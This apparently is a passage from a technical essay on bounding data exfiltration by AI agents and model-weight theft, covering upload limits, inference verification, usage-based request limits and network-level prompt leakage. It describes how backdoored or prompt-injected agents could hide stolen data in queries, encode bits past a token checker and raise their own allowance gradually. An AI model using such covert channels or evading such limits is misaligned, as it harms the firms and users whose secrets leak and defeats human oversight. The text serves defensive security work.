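Separate caches can answer fewer queries than a shared one. *CacheSolidarity* cites earlier measurements in which 9% to 60% of requests shared their beginning with another request from the same user, and up to 30% with a request from a different user. Giving each user a separate cache would prevent reuse between users, and giving each task its own would also prevent some reuse by the same user. Whole queries probably match less often than the beginnings of prompts, so the loss for a research gateway may be smaller than these figures suggest.

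Giving each task its own cache also lets more repeated requests out, because every new cache starts empty. Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks a day using the agent with two possible requests. If all the tasks share a cache with a one-day window, the agents can send a total of 2.3 bits a day, again leaving timing aside. With a new cache for each task, they can send 232 bits. For the list of 1,024 pages, the totals are about 8,770 bits with a shared cache and 19,970 with separate ones, since a shared cache lets out a request for each page only once a day and the agents run out of new pages.

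For most firms, a separate cache for each user is a reasonable compromise. It answers repeated queries from any of one person's tasks without sending them out again, and an outsider using the customer assistant cannot read it. If the same person runs some tasks with access to private files and others that strangers can influence, those tasks also need separate caches, because they could otherwise signal to each other through the shared one.

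## Why do volume limits protect model weights better than passwords?

A volume limit has to allow at least as much data as a system needs to send for its normal work. If that is L bytes a day and a secret is S bytes long, a thief who takes over the whole allowance needs S/L days to move the secret. The limit is therefore close to a guarantee only if the secret is far larger than all the legitimate traffic sent while the secret is still valuable.

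Volume limits can't protect a password because it is too small. The gear agent's 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so a cap that lets one ordinary question through also lets the key through. Limits can protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are much larger. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the weights of a leading model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. A 1,000 GB set of weights is about 30 billion times as large as the key.

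### Upload limits for AI companies

Model weights are huge, while most other data that people want to protect, such as emails or source code, is small. A company could therefore cap the total data leaving the servers that run its model. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker with complete control of those servers could not get the weights out over the network, but users would still receive their answers. Ryan Greenblatt worked this idea out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

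Greenblatt was most uncertain about how much text a model would generate compared with the size of its weights. He expected the ratio to stay moderate for a company's best model, because a company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. Even so, he thought the data sent out over the model's lifetime might be a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, so he looked for ways to send less. Users' prompts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning need not be sent out of the data centre. The answers can be compressed by running a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, both inside and outside the data centre. The weaker model predicts what the strong model will write, so only corrections to its predictions have to be sent out.

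One of Greenblatt's examples shows how much this protection depends on compression. A future model with 100,000 GB of weights writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At two bytes per token, the books total 1.6 million GB, or 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt optimistically assumed that compression could reduce each token to 0.1 bits, shrinking the books to 10,000 GB, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in a small experiment with weak models, his colleague Fabien Roger only got somewhat below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit, the books are as large as the weights, so a limit high enough to let the books out would also let the weights out.

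Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of being a cheap way to force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He added that he was not a security expert and that the companies had the figures to settle the question.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced a first version of such a limit, called "egress bandwidth controls", when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic singled them out as experimental among more than 100 new security measures. The limit slows a thief down, and trying to go faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

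The 2025 controls did not yet guarantee that the weights were safe. Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The security standard it was trying to meet also does not cover states that target the company specifically or insiders with continuing access to the weights.

### When the answers are the product

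A company that serves a model to the public has trouble meeting the condition, because capping the answers would cut off its customers. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and the company's servers may send out 800 GB a day. A thief who controls all of that traffic can copy the weights out in 1.25 days.

This example may be too pessimistic, because a large company spreads its traffic over several data centres, and each can have its own lower limit. If ten sites are each capped at 80 GB a day, a thief inside one of them needs 12.5 days to take the weights. But every site that runs the model holds a copy of them, so a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 1.25 days, as before. The time needed therefore depends on the combined limit of all the sites the thief controls.

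If a company let a total of 10 GB of data leave each day, stealing 1 TB of model weights would take 100 days. To stretch the theft to a year, the company would have to allow no more than 2.7 GB a day. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* points out that compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to move, so the limit would have to be lower to allow for it.

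A cap of 10 GB a day is very tight for a public service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 AI chips running a model with 671 billion parameters sends out about 1.4 MB of text per second, or about 120 GB a day. They call the estimate imprecise, and it assumes a high rate of output. At that rate, the cap would allow less than a tenth of the group's output. The model's weights take up 1,342 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a thief who took over all of the group's output could copy them out in about 11 days.

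### A cap built into the hardware

The condition is easier to meet when a company uses its best model mainly for its own research. The draft SL5 standard is written for such a company, one that is close to fully automating AI research and gets more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a larger network that is itself disconnected from the outside world. Anything that needs direct access to the weights, such as training or running the model, happens inside an enclave.

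Hardware enforces the physical bandwidth limit at the boundary of each enclave. The organisation sets the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that moving the weights out would take unacceptably long. The draft gives no figure for the limit.

Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach requires the protected models to be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the organisation needs other controls. The draft also describes ways to meet this condition. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. The enclave can remove the model's reasoning from its answers and combine results before sending them out. The protected model can also write only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

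The cap causes problems for training spread over several locations. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly over a network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. The draft lists as an open question whether such training is still feasible. Disks are also a way around the cap, since one shipment can contain the whole model. For these transfers, security depends on the encryption and on the people who handle the disks.

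Even a perfect cap leaves an intruder free to use the model where it is. Greenblatt considered this less bad than losing the weights, but still a source of huge problems. The intruder could also get a short answer out, such as the solution to a technical problem, under almost any limit.

### Checking what the permitted traffic carries

Greenblatt expected that a thief could use only a small part of the outgoing traffic, because customers would notice answers altered to carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) turns this expectation into a measured limit. The volume of traffic stays the same, but the thief can use much less of it.

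The method relies on language models being more predictable than they appear. A model chooses each token at random according to a set of probabilities, but the computer derives its random choices from a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same text. Tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token, but in the researchers' experiments this could happen at only about 2% of positions.

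The check has several steps:

1. The company logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed.
2. A separate server, which the thief must not control, picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs its own trusted copy of the model on each one and calculates how likely each token was, given the seed and the usual rounding differences.
4. It flags tokens that an honest run would hardly ever have produced.

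The server can check an answer by processing the finished text in a single pass, which takes considerably less compute than generating it again one token at a time. It also needs to check only a small share of the traffic. Suppose the company sends 1,000 GB a day in answers of 2 kB each, and 1% of them carry stolen data. Checking about 100,000 of the 500 million answers, or 0.02%, would find about 1,000 that carry stolen data.

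To avoid being flagged, a thief has to use tokens that the checker would accept. The thief can send nothing at a position where the checker accepts only one token, and one bit where it accepts two. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, an unchecked answer of 1,000 tokens could carry 17,000 bits. If the checker accepts two tokens at 2% of the positions and one at the rest, the same answer can carry about 20 bits.

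The limit the researchers measured is looser than this, partly because honest runs occasionally produce tokens that look suspicious. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the capacity a thief could use to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example with 800 GB of traffic a day, the thief could use less than 4 GB a day, so stealing a 1,000 GB model would take more than 250 days instead of 1.25.

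How practical this is depends on how often it raises false alarms, which the paper reports inconsistently. The abstract gives a rate of less than 1 in 100, while the list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. If the rate is per token, as the design of the checker suggests, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off up to five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in 20 would set off any at the lower rate. The lower rate is probably the intended one, but a company would want to measure it on its own traffic.

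The 0.5% figure is a worst case for the thousands of ordinary answers the researchers might have in mind. It assumes a thief who knows exactly which tokens the checker will accept, and most real thieves would manage less. The figure may not hold for prompts an attacker has chosen, because the researchers leave open whether someone could find prompts that allow more choices than ordinary chats do. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the log, predict which answers the server will check, or send data by other means, such as the timing of the answers.

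### Large and small secrets in an agent's reach

This check detects a server that changes what the model wrote, so it would not stop the compromised agents described earlier. If the model itself has a backdoor or is following an injected instruction, the trusted copy, given the same inputs, will write the same query, stolen data included, and the query will pass. The researchers note a similar gap for a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

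A short secret could still leak even if some other check cut the agent's capacity to 0.5% of its original level. With 120 bits per task instead of 24,000, the gear agent could send its 256-bit key in three tasks.

The size of the secret therefore matters even more for an agent that sends research queries than for an AI company. The table applies the gear agent's maximum of 300,000 bytes a day to different things an agent might be able to read. The sizes of the code repository and customer record are assumptions.

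| What the agent can read | Size | Time for all of it to leave | Smallest part worth stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | One query | Nearly all of it |
| Name of a company the firm plans to buy | About 20 bytes | One query | The name |
| Customer database | 10 MB | 34 days | One customer's record, about 100 bytes |
| Code repository | 500 MB | 4.6 years | A password left in the code |
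| Model weights | 1,000 GB | About 9,100 years | Probably most of the file |

The last column matters as much as the size. A volume limit protects a customer database well against someone who wants to copy all of it, such as a competitor or a criminal who sells records in bulk. It doesn't protect the name and contract price of the firm's most important customer, which fit in one query. Similarly, copying a whole code repository would take years, by which time much of the code would have changed, but an access key that a programmer left in a file can leak in a single query.

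A language model is also unusually good at finding the valuable part of a file. An ordinary program that steals data might have to send whole files for a person to search later, but a compromised agent can read the files itself and send only the conclusion. With 20 queries of 200 characters, the gear agent can send 4,000 characters per task. It would need 15 tasks to send a 20-page merger plan of about 60,000 characters, but the target's name and the price would fit in a single query.

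Weights are different because, as far as anyone has shown, no single line of them is worth much without the rest. Greenblatt suggested that the company could make partial theft harder still by regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which doesn't affect what the model writes. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle wouldn't fit together unless the thief worked out how to realign them. A firm can get similar protection for a key by replacing it often, but not for a fact such as the name of a company it plans to buy.

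## How should the limits be set from observed usage?

The running example uses a limit of 20 queries per task to keep the arithmetic easy. A firm whose agents are already at work can set a better limit from its logs, which record how many queries an ordinary task takes. If the limit is just above that number, uncompromised agents will rarely reach it and a compromised agent will have few spare queries.

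Comparing traffic with a recorded norm is an old technique in network security. Filters that detect spyware in office traffic learn from a period of ordinary web browsing, then flag unusual volumes, request sizes or delays between requests. In its security control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, the US standards institute NIST suggests analysing traffic profiles for departures from the expected volume and type. These methods mostly raise alarms. A limit that stops a task needs more careful statistics, because each mistake interrupts somebody's work.

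### The procedure

1. Log the traffic. For each task, the gateway records the number of requests, the length of each query, the size of each answer and the time between identical queries.
2. Group the tasks by type, such as quick lookups and supplier comparisons.
3. Remove suspect runs, for example those in which the agent contacted an unknown server or got stuck in a loop of errors.
4. Choose a percentile for each limit. The 99th percentile of requests per task is the number that 99% of tasks do not exceed.
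5. Run the limits without enforcing them. The gateway forwards everything and notes which tasks it would have stopped.
6. Enforce the limits.
7. Repeat the measurement after each change of model or tool.

A limit set at the 99th percentile of recorded usage stops at most 1% of the recorded tasks by definition. The trial run is necessary because next month's tasks may be different.

Somebody other than the agent has to assign the task type before the agent reads any outside text. Otherwise, a compromised agent could describe a quick lookup as a large study and get the larger allowance.

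The log also needs protection, since queries can contain anything the agent has read. The gateway can count repeats by storing a keyed fingerprint of each query, a short code that is the same for identical queries and does not reveal the text. The firm needs the full text only for runs somebody has to inspect, and can delete the rest after a few weeks.

Percentiles work less well for setting the caching window, because a longer window hides more repeated queries but makes answers less fresh. The recorded intervals between repeats show how often these two aims conflict. If agents often check a price again after an hour because they need the new one, the gateway has to send the query out again, and each refresh has to count towards the request limit.

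### What the log will contain

An agent's outgoing traffic includes much more than searches. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye recorded the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Each agent worked in a sandbox while a proxy decrypted its traffic, and all seven received the same instructions for a small Python game.

Several of the agents sent a request to the model's provider for every prompt or tool call. Each request repeated the whole conversation so far, so the requests grew as the work went on. Requests from Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, grew from about 50 kB to more than 200 kB. Most requests from Anthropic's Claude Code were between 200 and 300 kB.

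A 250 kB call to the model can carry 2 million bits, as much as 1,667 of the gear agent's searches. A single size cap for all traffic would have to allow these calls, so it would also allow a search query of the same length. The gateway should therefore keep separate logs and limits for research queries and for calls to the model. The firm can leave calls to the model out of the leakage bound only if it trusts the provider with everything the agent reads.

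Telemetry, the usage reports that software sends to its maker, needs its own category. With telemetry on, Claude Code sent almost a thousand such requests in a run, totalling 2.4 MB. Pye found that blocking telemetry, where possible, did not affect how well the agents worked, but it did change their traffic. Google's Gemini CLI made over a hundred more attempts, with a total volume about 150 times larger, probably because it kept retrying. If a firm recorded its baseline with telemetry blocked and counted every attempt, its request limit would mostly reflect attempts to reach a blocked address rather than the agent's work.

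The logging has to happen at the network level because some parts of the editors ignored the proxy settings, and a log that relied on those settings would have missed their traffic. All seven agents uploaded a test report to a public file-sharing site when asked, and Zed did so without requesting confirmation. A firm whose programmers need to upload files should set a separate cap for uploads, because a cap large enough for a file is far too high for a question.

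The study shows what kinds of traffic to expect, but a firm cannot take percentiles from it because it covers only a few runs of each agent on one small project. The agents have also changed since 2025, and Pye's company sells a firewall for controlling this kind of traffic.

### An invented example

The usage figures here are invented. A firm records 10,000 normal tasks. The 99th percentile is 31 requests per task and the 99.9th is 60. Each query can carry 1,200 bits, as before.

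| | Limit of 31 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks stopped, of 10,000 | About 100 | About 10 |
| Bits that can leave in one task | 37,200 | 72,000 |
| Tasks needed to leak the 10 MB database | 2,151 | 1,112 |

At 100 tasks a day, the lower limit interrupts about one ordinary task a day. The higher limit interrupts about one every ten days, but it nearly doubles what a compromised agent can send.

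A limit that stops 1% of all tasks may stop a much larger share of one type. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks were supplier comparisons, and all the tasks with more than 31 requests were among them. A limit of 31 would then stop one supplier comparison in ten. The other 9,000 tasks might be lookups that never need more than eight requests, so the same limit would be almost four times the most they need. With a separate limit for each type, the firm could allow more requests for supplier comparisons and fewer for lookups.

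The bound of 37,200 bits assumes that all 31 queries are 200 characters long. Few honest tasks are likely to send that many queries and make them all that long, so the firm can also cap the total number of characters a task may send. If 99% of tasks send no more than 2,500 characters in total, a cap at that level lowers the bound to 15,000 bits, plus about 240 for the choice of where one query ends and the next begins. The drawback is that honest tasks could exceed this limit too.

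### How many ordinary tasks the limits stop

If a firm sets the request limit, the query cap and the answer cap each at the 99th percentile, together they can stop from 1% to 3% of ordinary tasks. The figure is 1% if the same tasks exceed all three limits, and 3% if no task exceeds more than one. To be sure of stopping no more than 1% of the recorded tasks, the firm can set each limit at about the 99.67th percentile.

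The firm should set the cap on query length by taking the longest query from each task and finding the 99th percentile of those lengths. If it uses the 99th percentile of all queries instead, the cap will be too low, because a task contains many queries. Suppose 99% of all queries have at most 200 characters, and the gateway stops any task with a longer one. If query lengths are independent, 18% of tasks with 20 queries will be stopped. A cap that is too low does less harm if the gateway only refuses the long query and lets the agent write a shorter one.

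Small samples can also make a limit look safer than it is. Suppose none of the first 300 tasks in the trial run goes over the limit. If the true overrun rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the firm can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without an overrun. As a rule of thumb, when there are no overruns, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of tasks.

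High percentiles depend on very few tasks. In the invented example, only ten tasks exceed 60 requests, so the true share of tasks above 60 could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 10,000. The range for tasks above the limit of 31 is proportionally narrower, at about 80 to 120 in 10,000. With fewer than 100 tasks of one type, the 99th percentile is the largest task on record, which is a reason not to divide the work into too many types.

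These calculations treat the tasks as independent. If 50 of the 300 tasks came from one employee's project, those 50 probably resemble each other, and the sample contains less information than 300 independent tasks would.

### When the baseline already contains a leak

If the agent was already compromised when the baseline was recorded, the baseline includes the leak as normal usage. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 recorded tasks leaked data, using 150 queries each. These tasks are the top 2% by number of queries, so the 99th percentile rises from 31 to 150 queries, and the new limit allows 180,000 bits per task.

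If only 50 tasks were leaking, the 99th percentile would still fall between 31 and 60, but the 99.9th would be 150. It takes more leaking tasks to distort a lower percentile, but a limit set there stops more honest work.

The firm should remove a task from the usage data because of what the agent did in it, such as sending text from a private file to a strange address, and not just because the task was large. If it removes the largest 1% of tasks and then sets the limit at the 99th percentile of the rest, the limit will stop about 2% of ordinary tasks. Somebody can read through the 100 largest tasks in a day or two, and may find that some were legitimate work the firm wants to allow.

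Inspecting the largest tasks does not help against a leak that affects most tasks. The backdoor in Zhang and Pei's study responds to ordinary words from its users' field, so it could be active in much of the recorded work. If it adds stolen data to each search without making extra searches, the number of requests looks normal and queries are longer in every task, so no task stands out.

The firm can get a cleaner baseline by measuring usage on invented documents and a fixed set of checked web pages, so that the agent has no real secrets to leak and reads nothing an attacker could have written. The firm can also give the same tasks to a model from another developer. If one model's queries are consistently twice as long as the other's, the firm should find out why before treating that length as normal.

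If the gateway recalculates its limits every month from the latest logs, a compromised agent can raise its own allowance by sending slightly more each month. The firm should keep the original baseline and require a person to approve any increase over it.

### A system that combines past usage with the user's request

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that follows much of this procedure. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine.

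The system uses a language model to sort past tasks, from runs that contained no attacks, into types. For each type, it lists the tools the agent used and sets thresholds at the 95th percentile for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens.

When a user makes a new request, a language model assigns it to a type and picks out any limits the user stated, such as one permitted recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. This happens before the agent reads any outside content. A program that doesn't use a language model then checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break the user's limits or use a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed a usage threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

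Du and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated tasks. They divided the tasks into five groups and set the limits for each group using the other four, so that no task influenced its own limits.

| Test set | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with the system | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
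| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The large improvements on the last three sets were measured on an older model, GPT-4.1. The researchers chose it partly because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost all the attacks on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence. On DTap, where they used GPT-5.4, about one attack in six still succeeded. An attack counted as successful if it caused any harmful action the attacker wanted, such as an unauthorised email, so the percentages do not measure how much data leaked.

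Most of the protection came from the limits that users stated in their requests, which reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds from past usage lowered it to 1.4%. On the part of DTap that simulates a telephone company, the usage thresholds did not reduce successful attacks. On AgentDyn, adding them lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.0% to 63.3%, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so this may be chance.

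A firm can copy this for research queries. If a user asks the agent to compare three named suppliers, the gateway could restrict page visits to those suppliers' websites. That would protect against leaks better than a limit set at any percentile of past visits, because it reduces the number of requests the agent can choose from.

The choice of percentile made little difference in these tests. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time with thresholds at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest recorded value. This is probably because an agent that exceeds a threshold only has to reconsider. A hard limit at the 95th percentile would stop one ordinary task in 20, so these results don't show that it would be a good choice.

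Some firms have no usage logs. For such cases, Du and colleagues tried setting the thresholds and tool lists from tasks invented by GPT-5.4. Attacks were hardly more successful, but on ASB the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. The invented tasks seem to have been less varied than the real ones, which left the agent without tools or calls it needed. Invented tasks can serve for a trial run, but a firm should not enforce limits based on them alone.

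The system also helped when honest agents ran into errors. In 12 tasks where the web page the user wanted was missing, the agent did nothing unsafe with the system in place. Without a defence, it did something unsafe in ten of them, mostly by trying other addresses that the user had not asked for. Such runs are worth removing from a baseline, because they raise the normal number of requests without adding useful work.

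When a request fits none of the known types, the system permits all tools and applies the highest threshold of any type, which would be wrong for preventing leaks. A gateway that enforces a leakage bound should instead start an unfamiliar task with a small allowance and a way to request more.

### Hard limits, alerts and requests for more

A hard limit stops the agent, whereas an alert threshold triggers a review by a person while the agent continues. Only hard limits therefore count towards the leakage bound.

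The thresholds in Du and colleagues' system are closer to alerts than to hard limits, although the alert goes to the agent itself. Each time the program holds a call, it multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A threshold that starts at 31 calls rises to 46 after the first hold, 69 after the second and 104 after the third, so the thresholds never stop an agent that insists. An honest agent that has read a malicious page may well reconsider when its call is held, but a backdoored one can repeat the call.

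In the invented example, the firm could set an alert at 31 requests and a hard limit at 60, which makes the bound 72,000 bits. At 100 tasks a day, somebody has to review about one alert a day, and nearly all will be false. If one task in 10,000 is an attack that goes over 31 requests, only about one alert in 100 is real. A careful attacker will stop at 31 requests and send 37,200 bits without causing an alert.

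Alternatively, the firm can set the hard limit at 31 and allow one extension per task. When the agent reaches the limit, the gateway pauses the task and asks an employee whether to allow another 29 requests. The agent can't choose the number. A task can leak at most 37,200 bits without approval and 72,000 bits with it, but an employee will have looked at the task before the gateway allows the extra requests.

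The employee should decide from the user's original request and the list of queries sent so far. They shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation, because a compromised agent can write a convincing one. Employees also start approving out of habit if they are asked too often. One approval request a day, shared among several people, is probably few enough for someone to read the list properly.

Telling the agent how many requests it has left does no harm. An honest agent can plan its searches and save a few for checking its answer. A compromised agent learns the number too, but the bound already assumes that it uses every request.

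### What a tight limit costs

The harm a limit does depends on how many tasks it interrupts and how much worse the answers become. An agent that runs out of searches can still write an answer from what it has found, and that answer may be nearly as good.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, measured this for agents that write research reports. They trained two versions of a small, 8-billion-parameter model. They rewarded both versions for the quality of the final report, and one of them also for the new evidence it found at each step. They then tested both on 128 questions, with limits of between 2 and 14 research turns. In each turn, an agent could send up to two searches or open up to two pages. When its turns ran out, it had to write its report.

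The agent trained on evidence scored 67.69 out of 100 with eight research turns, while the other agent's best score was 66.41, with twelve turns. In the main test, which allowed up to 19 turns, the agent trained on evidence scored 70.6 on the same questions. Cutting its limit from 19 turns to eight therefore lowered its score by about three points, although these scores come from separate runs with one report per question.

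At the gateway, 19 turns allow up to 38 requests, or 45,600 bits at 1,200 bits each. Eight turns allow up to 16 requests, or 19,200 bits. Going from 19 turns to eight therefore lowers the bound on leaked data by 58% and the quality of the reports by about 4%. The trade-off may be different for other kinds of work. A report can leave out a minor point and still be useful, but an agent that has to check 40 suppliers can't do the job with 16 requests.

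The same experiments give a reason to measure usage again after a change of model. The average number of turns used by the agent rewarded for evidence fell from 13.2 early in training to 7.8 near the end. If a firm replaced the early version with the late one and kept the old limit, a compromised agent could use the spare allowance.

An agent can also make more requests than its work needs. Zhu and colleagues gave both agents a small reward, up to 5% of the total for the final result, for the number of tool calls they made. An agent trained like this may go on searching after it has found the answer, and the extra searches will look normal in the firm's log. To find out how many searches a task needs, the firm can repeat a sample of past tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 30 requests and compare the answers. If the answers with 20 requests are as good as those with 30, the firm can choose 20,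 whatever the 99th percentile is.

### When the work needs more than the firm can afford to leak

Usage data shows how many queries the work takes, but the amount of data the firm can tolerate losing depends on what the agent can read. The last step is therefore to compare the most data that could leak under the limits with the data being protected.

Suppose the firm inspects its logs every quarter and therefore decides that stealing its whole 10 MB customer database must take at least 90 days. At 100 tasks a day, the theft would have to be spread across 9,000 tasks. That allows 8,888 bits per task, or seven free-text queries. But the 99th percentile of ordinary use is 31 queries per task, so a limit of seven might stop a large part of the work.

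A shared daily limit may resolve this conflict. A per-task limit has to leave room for the largest ordinary task, while a daily limit only has to cover the combined use of all tasks. If the average task sends six queries, 100 tasks send about 600 a day. A limit of 740 queries a day, shared by all agents that can read the database, would let out at most 111,000 bytes a day, so the theft would take 90 days. On a busy day, some tasks would have to wait until the next day.

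If even the average use is too high, the firm has to restrict the queries themselves. Replacing free text with the supplier form described earlier, which allows a million different queries, makes a much larger difference than the choice between two percentiles. The table shows the most that could leave if all 100 tasks a day were compromised, leaving timing aside and counting 100 bytes for a customer record:

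| Kind of query | Requests per task | Bytes per day | Customer records per day | Days to leak the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1,200 bits | 60 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 12 |
| Free text, 1,200 bits | 31 | 465,000 | 4,650 | 22 |
| Supplier form, 20 bits | 60 | 15,000 | 150 | 667 |
| Supplier form, 20 bits | 31 | 7,750 | 77 | 1,291 |

Lowering the limit from 60 to 31 roughly doubles the time a thief needs, while switching to the form multiplies it by 60. With the form, the firm can choose the more generous percentile and still far exceed its 90-day target.

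Even under the limits in the strictest row, 77 customer records could leak a day, which may be too many if the records are medical. In that case the agent should not be able to read the database while it can send queries. The same applies to secrets small enough to fit in one query, such as the encryption key and the project budget. The gear agent doesn't need either to compare suppliers, so the firm should remove both from the agent's knowledge base.

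## What still gets through, and which other defences cover it?

Removing a secret from the agent's knowledge base works only if the task does not need that secret. If the task does need it, a single query can still leak a short secret under any workable limit. The firm also can't hide the user's question from the agent. If the question is confidential, even an honest agent reveals something about it by searching for the answer.

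### What the choice of websites reveals

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer on the network, such as an internet provider, who can see which domains an agent contacts, when, and how much data passes, but not the pages or the search terms. Running the language model on the firm's own computers does not prevent this, because the agent still has to contact websites.

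The observer first runs a similar agent on other prompts and records the domains it visits. A language model then receives five of these examples and the list of domains from a real user's task, and tries to reconstruct the user's prompt.

In the main test, an open-source agent called GPT Researcher worked on 20 prompts from a public collection and visited about 70 domains for each. A second model compared the prompts the observer reconstructed with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reconstructions matched the purpose of the request (0.77 on average) and the kind of source it needed (0.74) more closely than its subject (0.52). The researchers say they recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts, but that figure is an average similarity score, not the share of prompts recovered. When a model rated overall similarity instead, the average was 0.42.

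An observer who watches for longer can also profile the user. The researchers took fictional users from an existing dataset, each with 32 known traits, and had an agent research a simulated week of questions generated for each one. The observer typically inferred 12 to 14 traits, and at most 19, with a similarity score above 0.7. Some of these successes mean little, since guessing that somebody has health insurance or is not a veteran would be right for most people in the United States. The researchers had also written five of each user's traits into the questions, although the observer often did moderately well on the others too.

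Tightening a request limit reduces this leak only slowly. When the observer saw a random-looking fifth of the domains, about 14 of 70, the score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and with a tenth it was still 0.61. The quality of the agent's reports hardly changed until they drew on less than a tenth of the domains, so a firm could cut the number of sites substantially with little loss of quality.

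Jeong and colleagues also ran decoy prompts alongside the real one. One decoy lowered the score for purpose to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. But decoys use up requests, and the gateway would have to choose them, because a compromised agent could hide data in decoys it wrote itself. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the domains from the local internet provider, but the VPN's operator can see them.

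### When a website asks the questions

A website can learn more than a passive observer because it decides which links to offer. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* tested an attacker who places an extra reference link on a page that an agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers pages on clearly different topics. The agent opens the one that suits its task, and the next page offers narrower topics. After a few choices, a language model reconstructs the user's question from the path, even though the agent never sends any private text.

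The researchers tested four agents, each with three language models, on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of conversation by 26 personas. They measured the attacker's accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the attacker recovers most of the true items and adds few false ones. The attacker scored 0.89 for the concepts in the forum questions, 0.79 for those in the conversations and 0.80 for facts about the personas.

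These scores exclude tasks in which the agent never produced a usable path, which were 6% of the forum questions and 17% of the conversation turns. The researchers had also put their link on 2,600 pages that earlier runs had shown the agents would visit, while a real attacker would first have to get a link onto such pages. The choices do carry the information, though. When the researchers replaced them with random ones in a test on OpenAI's Codex, F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.1.

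The attack needed about six attempts per question. If each page offered four topics, six choices would carry 12 bits, compared with the 24,000 bits that the gear agent can send in a task. This is enough because the attacker only has to identify one plausible question among many, and a language model fills in the rest. A request limit would have to be extremely low to help, because the first choice alone revealed 54% of the concepts in the forum questions, and a fifth added almost nothing to what the first four had revealed.

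The researchers tested four existing defences, which separate instructions from data, filter the agent's messages, check that actions fit the task or track the flow of sensitive data. None lowered F1 by more than 0.03, so the researchers designed their own. Their retrieval layer downloads everything linked from a page, whatever the task, and the agent then chooses among the local copies, so outsiders can't see which ones it picks. When the agent needs something else, the layer mixes that request with randomly chosen ones.

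This lowered F1 to 0.39 for both the forum questions and the personas. It also raised page downloads per forum question from 6.5 to 27.9, above the gear agent's limit of 20. Like the gateway's own retries, these automatic downloads need not count towards the limit, but the pages the agent asks for should. The defence works by adding false leads. The attacker's guesses still included 91% of the true concepts, so someone who can rule out the false ones by other means may still learn the question. Cached-only browsing, as in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, stops outside websites from seeing which pages the agent chooses.

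### Honest queries that add up

An agent can also disclose a private fact by spreading it over several harmless searches, even when no attacker is steering it. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks to measure this "mosaic effect". In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a company called Lee's Market in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in an internal document, then includes that figure in a third search because the next question depends on it. Anyone who sees all three searches can work out that online traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15%.

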